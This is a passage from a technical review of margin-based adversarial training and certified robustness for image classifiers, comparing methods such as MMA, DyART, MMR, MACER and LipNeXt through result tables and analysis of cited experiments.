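Replacing the linear estimate with FAB distances lowered accuracy under APGD from 14.29% to 5.40%, although FAB takes far more computation. Brooks and colleagues infer that a more accurate distance does not necessarily improve robustness. That is true as worded, but the drop is not evidence that accurate distances do harm. Both networks have zero accuracy under AutoAttack, so the one with FAB distances may just be easier for APGD to attack. Adding the soft boundary then raised accuracy under APGD by 20 points but left it at zero under AutoAttack, which again looks more like masking than robustness.

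There is also reason to expect little from a better distance alone, because with a hinge loss the distance's value only determines whether an image still contributes to the loss. The weights change according to the distance's derivative. Brooks and colleagues don't explain how they differentiated the FAB distance without DyART's formula. If their program treated the distance as a constant, the margin term had no gradient and the network trained on cross-entropy alone. The 5.40%, compared with 0% for ordinary training, suggests that the term had some effect, but we can't tell whether the derivative was even roughly right.

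The remaining explanation, which Brooks and colleagues favour, is that DyART succeeds because it computes the gradient of the margin accurately. They say they only suspect this when they discuss the DyART result, but they list it as a finding in their conclusions.

Theory supports DyART's gradient over that of the linearized loss, since DyART's update uses the scores at the boundary point and the linearized loss uses those at the clean image. However, no two runs differ only in the gradient. Full DyART also uses a margin weight of 1,000 instead of 25, and its learning rate and batch size were tuned in a separate search. It also uses burn-in and the exponential cost, which don't appear in the labels of the two FAB versions.

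Even a clean comparison between those two versions would not rule out a simpler explanation, that the gain comes from lowering the loss at perturbed images in general and the exact formula adds little. DyART trains on perturbed images, while none of the versions with the linear estimate does. Fixed-budget adversarial training also trains on perturbed images, and it gives robustness to AutoAttack without computing a margin gradient. Testing this explanation would require training one VGG-16 with a fixed budget and another at DyART's boundary points without the factor 1/‖∇_x φ‖. Brooks and colleagues trained neither. Xu and colleagues kept the factor in every DyART run they report. They also compare DyART with MMA, which drops the factor, but MMA uses a different boundary search and cost function too.

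The same experiment shows that using the margin gradient isn't enough to make a network robust. The DyART network with the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, had 18.77% accuracy under APGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. It may have come from the first stage of the search, which used the DyART loss for only three epochs after 25 epochs of burn-in. If so, it had too little training to become robust. If it came from the full 200 epochs, then the correct gradient formula with the wrong learning rate or batch size produces the same false appearance of robustness as the linearized loss. Xu and colleagues reached 54.69% under AutoAttack at about the same clean accuracy with a larger network and weight averaging, so the steep loss of clean accuracy on VGG-16 may not be typical of DyART.

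A more direct test would be to apply a small update to the same network along each candidate gradient separately and measure how the margins change. *ExGrad* (2026) builds a training method on a similar procedure. For every batch, it makes a trial update along each of several gradients, measures the change in the margin on adversarial examples, restores the weights, and combines the gradients into a single update. It does this because a step can lower the loss it was derived from but barely raise this margin, or even shrink it for some examples. Making the same trial steps but measuring distances to the boundary would show how much the constant denominator limits margin growth, without training eight networks to the end.

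Changing which distance the loss enlarges hasn't helped so far either. In *Margin-based regularization for deep neural networks*, Brooks modified both the linearized loss and DyART to maximize "constrained margins", which predict accuracy on new images better than ordinary margins do. This improved neither accuracy on new images nor robustness.

### What the clean loss does in MMA

In early CIFAR-10 experiments, Ding and colleagues tried weights of one third, one half and two thirds for MMA's clean loss, which is the cross-entropy of the unperturbed images, and chose one third. They then trained networks with and without the clean loss at three values of the threshold d_max, running each configuration twice. This test is much better controlled than the one on VGG-16 because it changes only one term and repeats every run.

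The table gives the average of the two runs, in percent. "All attacks" means white-box PGD together with adversarial examples from the other networks in the study.

| d_max | Clean loss | Clean accuracy | 8/255, white-box PGD | 8/255, all attacks | 16/255, all attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12/255 | no | 88.2 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| 12/255 | yes | 88.8 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 10.6 |
| 20/255 | no | 87.3 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
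| 20/255 | yes | 86.2 | 48.4 | 46.5 | 16.9 |
| 32/255 | no | 86.2 | 54.9 | 46.7 | 16.0 |
| 32/255 | yes | 84.6 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 18.6 |

Under white-box PGD alone, the clean loss lowers accuracy by 3 to 6 points at 8/255. With the transferred examples included, the difference at that budget almost disappears. At d_max = 32/255, the clean loss raised accuracy from 46.31% to 47.18% in one run and lowered it from 47.12% to 45.95% in the other. The clean loss helps more clearly at 16/255, where it adds about 3 points for the two larger thresholds.

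The most consistent effect of removing the clean loss is a wider gap between the two kinds of test. Transferred examples lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 3.5 to 8.9 points across the six networks without the clean loss, compared with 0.2 to 3.0 points with it. White-box PGD therefore misses more adversarial examples when the clean loss is absent.

Ding and colleagues attribute this to a flat loss around the images, which hampers PGD. They took 50 training and 50 test images, ran PGD at 8/255, and kept the perturbations that failed. They then plotted the logit margin loss at evenly spaced points between each image and its perturbed version. Most curves were nearly flat without the clean loss and tilted with it.

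The plots alone are weak evidence for this. The clean loss also rewards larger scores, so the curves could become steeper even if the boundary and the best direction of attack stayed the same. The smaller transfer gap is better evidence because it shows that PGD missed fewer adversarial examples.

Adding a loss on clean images lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points at the two larger thresholds. Ding and colleagues attribute this drop to stronger attacks during training, which they argue shift the emphasis from accuracy to robustness. At d_max = 12/255, clean accuracy rose slightly even though the transfer gap also shrank.

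The paper describes the transfer gap on MNIST as almost zero, which is true for small perturbations, and concludes that the data set matters as well as the method. At the largest l-infinity budget, 0.4, transferred examples lowered accuracy by about 3 points with the clean loss and 4 to 5 points without it.

It is unclear how much the clean loss helps against attacks stronger than PGD. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack only on MMA networks trained with the clean loss, and the robust accuracy of the main CIFAR-10 network fell by almost 6 points. PGD already missed more adversarial examples on the networks trained without the clean loss, so their robust accuracy would probably fall at least as much.

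### Settings inside DyART

Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack for all of their component tests, so their appendix is more reliable evidence on the exponential cost than the VGG-16 experiment. Setting α to zero removes the preference for small margins, so every margin below the cutoff r₀ gets the same weight, as with a hinge. (The printed formula divides by α, but its gradient is still well defined at zero.) The table shows results in percent for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, where λ is the weight of the margin term.

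| α | r₀ | λ | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16/255 | 1,000 | 85.10 | 54.78 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 16/255 | 1,000 | 85.55 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| 8 | 16/255 | 1,000 | 86.36 | 53.93 | 20.08 |
| 8 | 16/255 | 3,000 | 86.05 | 54.24 | 20.52 |
| 0 | 20/255 | 1,000 | 82.23 | 54.82 | 24.80 |

Removing the preference for small margins changed accuracy at 8/255 by 0.09 points, less than the spread between runs. A stronger preference, α = 8, improved clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy at the larger budgets. On Tiny-ImageNet, with r₀ = 32/255 and λ = 500, raising α from 0 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 46.19% to 49.71% and left accuracy at 8/255 at about 18%. The exponential cost function thus mainly helps clean accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DyART is more robust at 8/255 because it prioritizes vulnerable images.

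The cutoff r₀ has a larger effect. Raising it from 16/255 to 20/255 with α = 0 lowered clean accuracy by almost 3 points and raised accuracy at 16/255 by more than 3, with no real change at 8/255. Tripling λ did very little on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because Xu and colleagues clipped each gradient to a maximum length of 0.1 in these runs. With clipping, a heavier margin term can change the direction of a step more easily than its size. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the limit was 1, raising λ from 500 to 2,000 with α = 0 and r₀ = 20/255 lowered clean accuracy by 7 points and did not improve accuracy at 8/255.

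The appendix gives less information about the accuracy of the distance. Xu and colleagues found that using 10 FAB iterations instead of 20 shortens a training step by more than a third, but they don't report robust accuracy with 10. If 10 iterations were enough, much of DyART's speed disadvantage would disappear.

DyART's lead over fixed-budget training at 8/255 was more than twice as large with group normalization as with batch normalization, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. The networks with group normalization also trained for 100 epochs instead of 200, without gradient clipping, and DyART used different values of α and λ.

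Tiny-ImageNet could have given a fairer comparison, since both kinds of network trained for 100 epochs there. Only one DyART setting, α = 10 with r₀ = 32/255 and λ = 500, appears in the results for both. With that setting, both kinds have the same average clean accuracy and the same average robust accuracy at all five budgets, to two decimal places, but the spreads differ. Separately trained sets of networks would rarely match this closely, so one set of averages was probably copied by mistake.

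## Provable lower bounds on the distance

All the robustness figures so far for MMA, DyART and the linearized losses were measured with attacks, so a stronger attack could still lower them. A certificate also covers perturbations that no known attack would find, so it can settle comparisons between networks. If a proof covers 60% of the test images for one network and an attack breaks 45% for another, leaving at most 55% robust, the first network is more robust on that test set, however good future attacks become.

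### Moving the walls of the linear region

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, turns the linearized distance into a guarantee by using the polytopes on which a ReLU network is linear. Crossing a wall of a polytope switches some unit on or off. Inside, the input a_j(x) to each unit j is a linear function of the image, so the distance to the nearest wall is

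d_B(x) = min over j of |a_j(x)| / ‖∇a_j(x)‖_q

Let d_B(x) be the distance from an image x to the boundary of the polytope around it on which the network is affine. Let d_D(x) be the smallest distance to a tie with another class, computed with that affine function. For a correctly classified image, if d_D is smaller than d_B, it is the exact margin. If d_B is smaller, it is a lower bound on the margin, because no perturbation shorter than d_B leaves the polytope or produces a tie within it.

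The score gap g(x) = 1 − x − 4·max(0, x − 0.3) has slope −1 at x = 0, so the linearized distance there is 1. But a unit switches on at 0.3, after which the gap falls five times as fast and reaches zero at 0.44. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.3. If the unit switched on at 1.2 instead, the linearized distance of 1 would be exact.

Maximum margin regularization (MMR) therefore pushes both kinds of boundary away from each training image:

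MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D)

Here d_D is negative for misclassified images, and the two γ are target distances. The second term is essentially the hinge of Elsayed and colleagues. The first term is new and addresses the main weakness of that hinge, because a ReLU network's scores can't be flat near an image and drop steeply further out unless there is a wall in between. The training loss is cross-entropy plus λ times the regularizer. In practice, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein average the first term over many nearby walls, starting with 10% of the hidden units and ending with 2%, so that each update moves more than one wall.

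They also trained networks without the wall term. On MNIST, with one hidden layer, ordinary training gave an average provable l2 distance of 0.34, while the perturbations found by a minimum-norm attack averaged 0.98. Adding only the linearized decision-boundary term raised the attack distance to 1.69 but left the provable distance at 0.35. With the full regularizer, the attack distance was still 1.69 and the provable distance was 0.69. The decision-boundary term may therefore have enlarged the margins, but the provable distance increased substantially only when the wall term was included.

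### Lower and upper bounds on robust error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Attacks give a lower bound on it, and proofs give an upper bound. The table shows both bounds, in percent, for a small convolutional network on the first 1,000 test images under l-infinity perturbation budgets. Wong and Kolter's method trains the network to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | MNIST, clean error | MNIST, robust error at 0.1 | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, robust error at 2/255 |
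| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.91 | 74.0 to 100 | 24.63 | 91.0 to 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.82 | 3.0 to 100 | 27.04 | 52.5 to 88.5 |
| Wong and Kolter | 1.26 | 4.4 | 38.91 | 46.6 to 48.0 |
| MMR | 1.65 | 6.0 | 34.61 | 57.5 to 61.0 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 1.19 | 3.6 | 35.38 | 47.9 to 54.2 |

A single figure means the two bounds are equal. On these CIFAR-10 images, MMR is certainly more robust than ordinary training. Combining MMR with adversarial training is probably more robust than adversarial training alone, but the ranges overlap slightly, so this isn't proved. Wong and Kolter's network is provably more robust than adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is almost 12 points lower.

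The results for l2 are weaker. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the robust error of the combined method lies between 43.9% and 53.3%. The range for adversarial training is 35.8% to 100%, so adversarial training may well be more robust.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein computed the upper bounds in the table with Wong and Kolter's verification method and an exact solver, because the bounds from their own polytope theorem were looser. For the MNIST network with a provable distance of 0.69, the theorem's bounds averaged 0.22. MMR still helps these verifiers because more units stay on or stay off for every perturbation within the budget, which leaves fewer cases to check. The solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images with an ordinary network and verified almost none of them. With MMR it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of them.

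For one fully connected network trained on German traffic signs, the theorem gave the exact l2 margin of 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. Checked against these exact values, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard minimum-norm attack, overestimated the margin by at least 10% for 18.5% of the test images, and by 235% in the worst case. An attack can thus be accurate on average but far off for particular images. The theorem gave no exact margins for the convolutional network on the same data, so this kind of check has limited scope.

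### Dividing the logit margin by a sensitivity bound

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, start from DyART's objective but replace the distance found by FAB with a provable one:

R(x) = min over i ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / L_yi

L_yi is an upper bound on how fast the score gap between classes y and i can change anywhere in input space. In the earlier example, tanh(3(1 − x)) at x = 0, the steepest slope is 3, so the lower bound R is 0.33, compared with a true distance of 1 and a linearized distance of 34. Using a global bound makes R conservative, but flat scores around the image can't inflate it as they do the linearized distance.

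The training loss is

cross-entropy + λ · g(R_soft), with R_soft = −(1/t) · log Σ over i ≠ y of exp(−t · (f_y − f_i)/L_yi)

where g is a decreasing function and only correctly classified images contribute to the second term. R_soft never exceeds R, and unlike R it depends on all the classes. Training differentiates L_yi too, so multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the second term unchanged. The method needs no attack during training.

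Its usefulness depends on how tight L_yi is. To improve on the usual product of layer norms, Fazlyab and colleagues write each ReLU as z/2 + |z|/2. For two layers with weight matrices W and G, this replaces the bound ‖G‖·‖W‖ with

½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖

which is never larger, because ‖GW‖ is at most ‖G‖·‖W‖. Over several layers the savings add up. On their MNIST network, the average L_yi fell from 266 to 64. At an l2 radius of 1.58, the old bound certified barely 1% of the images and the new one certified 63%.

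The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column shows the best certified accuracy among the methods they compared.

| Data and l2 budget | Clean | PGD | Certified | Best competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 96.27 | 88.04 | 63.37 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 74.82 | 72.31 | 64.16 | 63.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 23.97 | 23.04 | 17.98 | 23.4 |

The Tiny-ImageNet result is more than 5 points behind the state of the art, although Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as on par. The MNIST result is a clear gain, but for a quarter of the images PGD found no error and the bound did not prove that none existed.

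### Certified radii from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size, because it uses only their outputs. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses the true class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no l2 perturbation shorter than

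(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it. It also holds only with high probability, since the probabilities are estimates from a finite sample.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, train the network to maximize this radius. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so they average the softmax probabilities over 16 noisy copies instead. With p̂_y and p̂_i as the averages for the true class and the strongest wrong class, the loss is

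−log p̂_y + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − (Φ⁻¹(p̂_y) − Φ⁻¹(p̂_i)))

The second term again applies only to correctly classified images. It stops pushing an image's radius up once the radius reaches σγ/2, which is 1 for σ = 0.25 and the chosen γ of 8. This cutoff also keeps the gradient of Φ⁻¹ from exploding as a probability approaches one.

The table compares three ways of training a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. The middle columns give certified accuracy in percent at four l2 radii.

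| Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Average radius | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0.416 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training with noise | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0.538 | 82.9 |
| MACER | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0.556 | 61.6 |

MACER has the largest average radius, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 is 4 points lower than that of adversarial training. Here too, a larger average does not mean higher accuracy at every radius. More noise allows larger radii to be certified but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1, MACER certifies 22% of the images at a radius of 1.75, but only 45% at radius zero.

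Later smoothing methods did better than MACER at large radii. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports that, at a radius of 1.75 on MNIST, MACER certifies 50% of the images, while its successors SmoothMix and DRT certify 71% and 70%.

### Comparing certified radii with attack budgets

Most attack-based tests use an l-infinity budget of 8/255, while MACER and Fazlyab and colleagues certify l2 radii. On CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate of radius r also covers every l-infinity perturbation up to r/√3072, or about r/55. The radius of 36/255 therefore covers only 0.65/255, less than a tenth of the usual budget. A radius of 0.5 covers 2.3/255, and covering 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. MACER's 22% certified accuracy at 1.75 therefore also holds at 8/255, though this is a weak guarantee.

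Converting an l2 radius to l-infinity assumes the worst case, and actual robustness can be much higher. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 42.5% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 108/255, which covers about 1.9/255 in l-infinity. Under an l-infinity attack, the network kept 68.8% accuracy at 2/255, but only 21.0% at 8/255.

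The results can be compared directly at one budget, an l2 length of 0.5, where Ding and colleagues' MMA network had 66% accuracy under AutoAttack and MACER had a certified accuracy of 59%. The networks differ, and MMA's clean accuracy was 7 points higher, but at this budget requiring a guarantee doesn't lower accuracy very much.

### The best certified results and the remaining gap

Certified accuracy has risen considerably since MMR. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine two losses in AD-CERT, the method they present in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The first loss trains the network to match, on attacked images, an adversarially trained teacher's predictions on the clean images. The second uses interval bound propagation, which computes an interval for each unit containing every value the unit can take within the perturbation budget, and penalizes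 the worst case at the output.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose layers never increase the l2 distance between two inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, so the scores from a single forward pass give a provable lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. SortNet, an older design, does the same for l-infinity distance.

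| Norm and budget | Method | Clean | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | MMR with adversarial training | 64.6 | 45.8 |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| l2, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.82 | 64.16 |
| l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 |

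At 2/255, the method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) comes within half a point of AD-CERT's certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 2.3 points higher.

At 8/255, even SortNet is 14 points below the 54.69% that DyART reached under AutoAttack without extra data, and its clean accuracy is 31 points below DyART's. Loose proofs explain little of this gap. AD-CERT's network has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so fewer than 1% of the images withstand the attack but lack a proof. Training a network to be provable lowers accuracy more. AD-CERT's teacher, which has the same architecture, had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. With the same architecture, the gap is therefore about 6 points in robust accuracy and 20 in clean accuracy. Much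 of the rest probably comes from DyART's larger network.

Without certificates, the teacher's true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between about zero and 42%, so the network is not necessarily fragile. MMA and DyART also train on perturbed images without any term that helps a verifier, so their networks are probably just as hard to certify. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise describe numerical Lipschitz bounds for standard pretrained networks as vacuous in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.

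Smoothing avoids this difficulty and remains hard to beat at larger radii. On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, MACER certified 43% of the images in 2020 with a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5, while a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certifies 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, MACER certifies 59% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, even with generated training images. However, LipNeXt's guarantee involves no sampling and takes one pass per image, while smoothing needs hundreds or thousands. Smoothing certificates may also be too cautious. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD to the certificates not using the network's Lipschitz continuity.

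A certificate can still be wrong about the program that runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that an input very close to the decision boundary can change class depending on how the software evaluates the network. The competition's rules count a counterexample against a proof only if it violates the specification with no numerical tolerance in one fixed software version. Rounding matters for images whose margin almost equals the budget, but it can hardly explain differences of several percentage points.

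## Measured distances in standard and robustly trained networks

Proofs rarely work on networks trained with MMA, DyART or a fixed budget, so researchers mostly measure their margins with attacks, which give only upper bounds on the true distances. Average margins also depend on how a study treats misclassified images. Some studies assign them a distance of zero, some assign a negative distance, and some exclude them.

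### Training images that stay at the boundary

Ding and colleagues tracked the l2 margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images during training. After every epoch, they ran 1,000 steps of DDN, a minimum-norm l2 attack, and plotted a histogram of the distances. They did this for one network trained with a fixed budget of 2.5 and one MMA network with a threshold d_max of 3.0.

In both networks, most margins started near zero and the average margin grew during training. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 in the fixed-budget network, compared with 20.4% in the MMA network. The fixed-budget network also raised some margins above its training budget of 2.5. Ding and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget training leaves hard images close to the decision boundary while moving the boundary further from easy ones. This agrees with their theorem, which guarantees only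 that an upper bound on the margin increases when the budget is larger than the margin.

The difference is too large to be chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points. But every misclassified image has a margin of zero, so it falls below 0.05. On test images, the fixed-budget network misclassified 34.8%, and two MMA runs with this threshold misclassified about 18%. If the error rates on training images were similar, most of the images below 0.05 were misclassified rather than correctly classified but very close to the boundary. The histograms would then mainly reflect the difference in accuracy.

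The comparison also favours MMA because 2.5 was the largest fixed l2 budget that Ding and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. The network trained with a budget of 1.0 had a test error of 16.8%, slightly below the MMA network's, and would probably have shown about as few margins near zero in a histogram.

### The same methods on test images

Ding and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the first 1,000 test images. The table gives the resulting l2 distances on CIFAR-10.

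| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Fixed budget 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| Fixed budget 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| MMA, d_max = 2.0 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| MMA, d_max = 3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

All four robust networks have a mean distance more than ten times that of the standard network. The differences between the robust training methods are much smaller.

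MMA leaves fewer test images at the boundary than fixed-budget training with a budget of 2.5, which has a lower quartile of zero because it misclassifies over a third of the images. The fixed-budget network still has the larger mean distance, 1.19 against 1.09, although MMA is designed to raise the average margin. Among correctly classified images, the means are about 1.83 for the fixed-budget network and 1.34 for MMA. With a budget of 1.0, fixed-budget training gives nearly the same distribution as MMA with a threshold of 2.0.

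MMA did better on MNIST. With a threshold of 6.0, its mean distance to the boundary was 2.76, while the best fixed-budget network had a mean of 2.54 and lower clean accuracy. The standard network's mean distance on MNIST was 1.57, about seventeen times its CIFAR-10 value.

### Average margins from robust accuracy

Most studies publish robust accuracies instead of distances, but the area under the curve of robust accuracy is the average margin. If R is an image's margin and the measurements stop at a budget T, the area is

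∫ from 0 to T of (robust accuracy at t) dt = average of min(R, T)

This is the average margin with every distance above T counted as T, and misclassified images counted as zero.

Xu and colleagues published accuracies under AutoAttack at 0, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16/255 for their CIFAR-10 comparison. The trapezoid rule joins these points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them, so each interval contributes its width times the average of the accuracies at its two ends. For fixed-budget training, the interval from 4/255 to 8/255 contributes 4 × (0.7124 + 0.5320)/2 = 2.49, in units of 1/255. The table gives the results for four methods, with totals calculated before rounding.

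| Interval (units of 1/255) | Fixed budget | MMA | TRADES | DyART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| 4 to 8 | 2.49 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 8 to 12 | 1.72 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| 12 to 16 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Average margin, capped at 16 | 8.34 | 7.34 | 8.57 | 8.62 |
| Same, correctly classified images only | 9.7 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 10.1 |

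The straight lines introduce little error. Leaving out the measurement at 2/255 changes each total by less than 0.02. Of the other methods compared, AWP reaches 8.5, MART 8.4, MAIL with TRADES 8.1 and GAIRAT 6.8.

DyART's lead over TRADES is only 0.05/255. A shift of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy at every budget, about the size of the reported spreads, would change an average by 0.03/255, so these figures do not establish which method is ahead. TRADES leads among correctly classified images, but DyART makes up the difference by classifying more images correctly.

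MMA's average is 1.0/255 below that of fixed-budget training, and over 60% of the gap comes from budgets between 4/255 and 12/255. The cap is unlikely to explain the gap, because in Ding and colleagues' tests, which went up to 32/255, margins beyond 16/255 added only about 0.5/255 more to MMA's average than to that of fixed-budget training.

Those tests also rank the two methods in the opposite order. With the same cap of 16/255, the accuracies that Ding and colleagues measured give an average distance of 7.6/255 for fixed-budget training and 7.7/255 to 7.8/255 for two MMA runs. Xu and colleagues' experiment gives a higher average than this for fixed-budget training and a lower one for MMA.

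### Why the measurements of MMA disagree

MMA looks better than fixed-budget training in the histograms of training images but worse in the AutoAttack averages. The use of training images cannot be the main reason for this difference, because MMA also produces fewer margins near zero on the l2 test images. It may still contribute, since a network can enlarge the margins of images it has seen without doing the same for new ones. Xu and colleagues observed a growing gap of this kind in robust accuracy.

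The choice of statistic matters more. The share of margins below 0.05 depends mostly on accuracy, while the average also depends on how far the boundary is from the easiest images. In the calculation with robust accuracies for the l2 networks, the average margin capped at 2.5 is 1.02 for both the network trained with a fixed budget of 2.5 and the MMA network with a threshold of 3.0. At a length of 2.5, 17.3% of the test images are still robust in the fixed-budget network and 8.7% in the MMA network. The fixed-budget network's larger mean under the Carlini-Wagner attack therefore comes almost entirely from distances above 2.5.

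AutoAttack hardly lowered the published accuracy of an l2 MMA network, so the l2 distances are probably more accurate than the l-infinity ones. By l2 distance, MMA does about as well on CIFAR-10 as training with a well-chosen fixed budget, whereas it does clearly worse for l-infinity.

MMA's advantage on MNIST shrinks with the larger set of attacks. Integrating accuracy under white-box and transferred PGD examples up to a length of 4.0 gives 2.58 for an MMA run with a threshold of 6.0 and 2.51 for a run with a fixed budget of 3.0. This lead is a third as large as under the Carlini-Wagner attack, partly because the integration stops at 4.0 and more margins exceed that length in the MMA run.

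### Minimum and average margin in standard training

Standard training also changes margins, even though its loss does not include them. In their 2019 workshop paper *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu found that standard training raises the minimum margin but lowers the average. They give each misclassified image a negative margin, equal in size to the distance the image would have to move to leave the wrongly predicted class.

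A theorem by Soudry and colleagues gives a reason to expect a larger minimum margin. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns a linear classifier toward the solution of a support vector machine, which maximizes the minimum margin. Wu and Yu tested this on the zeros and ones in MNIST, which a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The minimum margin rose toward that of the support vector machine, while the average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and then kept falling.

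The hardest images determine the minimum distance to the decision boundary, and moving the boundary away from them can bring it closer to the many easy ones. The two vertical strips that Yan and colleagues used show the same conflict.

Wu and Yu found the same pattern in small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the minimum margin rose while the average margin fell. A network that still makes errors has a negative minimum margin, so a rising minimum means that a smaller change to the image would correct its worst error. Higher accuracy alone would raise the average, because fewer images would have negative margins. The fall in the average therefore suggests that the distances of correctly classified images shrank considerably.

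The evidence is weaker for the neural networks than for the linear classifier. Wu and Yu estimated Hein and Andriushchenko's lower bound on these distances for 500 images, rather than attacking the images to find the distances. For each image, they sampled about 50,000 surrounding points and took the steepest slope among them. Sampling can miss a steeper slope, so the result is not a guaranteed bound. If the slopes near the images grow during training, the estimate can also fall more than the true distance.

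Two additions to training raised the estimated average margin of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 0.09 to 0.31, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%. One is a term that rewards a large average margin in the last layer's features. The other is a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. The penalty alone raised the margin to 0.26, so it accounts for most of the gain.

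Their PGD results give little independent support for these averages. The standard CIFAR-10 network had 37.1% accuracy at an l2 perturbation length of 0.3 and 36.3% at 0.4, and such a small drop suggests that the attack failed. By comparison, Ding and colleagues' standard network had almost no accuracy at 0.5.

### Nearby boundaries in many directions

The margin is only the shortest distance to the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured the distance in other directions for two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an l2 budget of 0.5. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and left out every image that either network misclassified.

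For each image, the researchers first searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, then in a direction perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. The table gives the percentage of images for which the boundary was further away than a given l2 distance. These percentages are the accuracies in the paper's appendix divided by each network's clean accuracy.

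| Length | Standard, closest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarial, closest direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the standard network, all 100 images had a decision boundary within a distance of 0.5 in each of ten perpendicular directions. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images in all ten directions, although it trains on only one perturbation of an image at a time.

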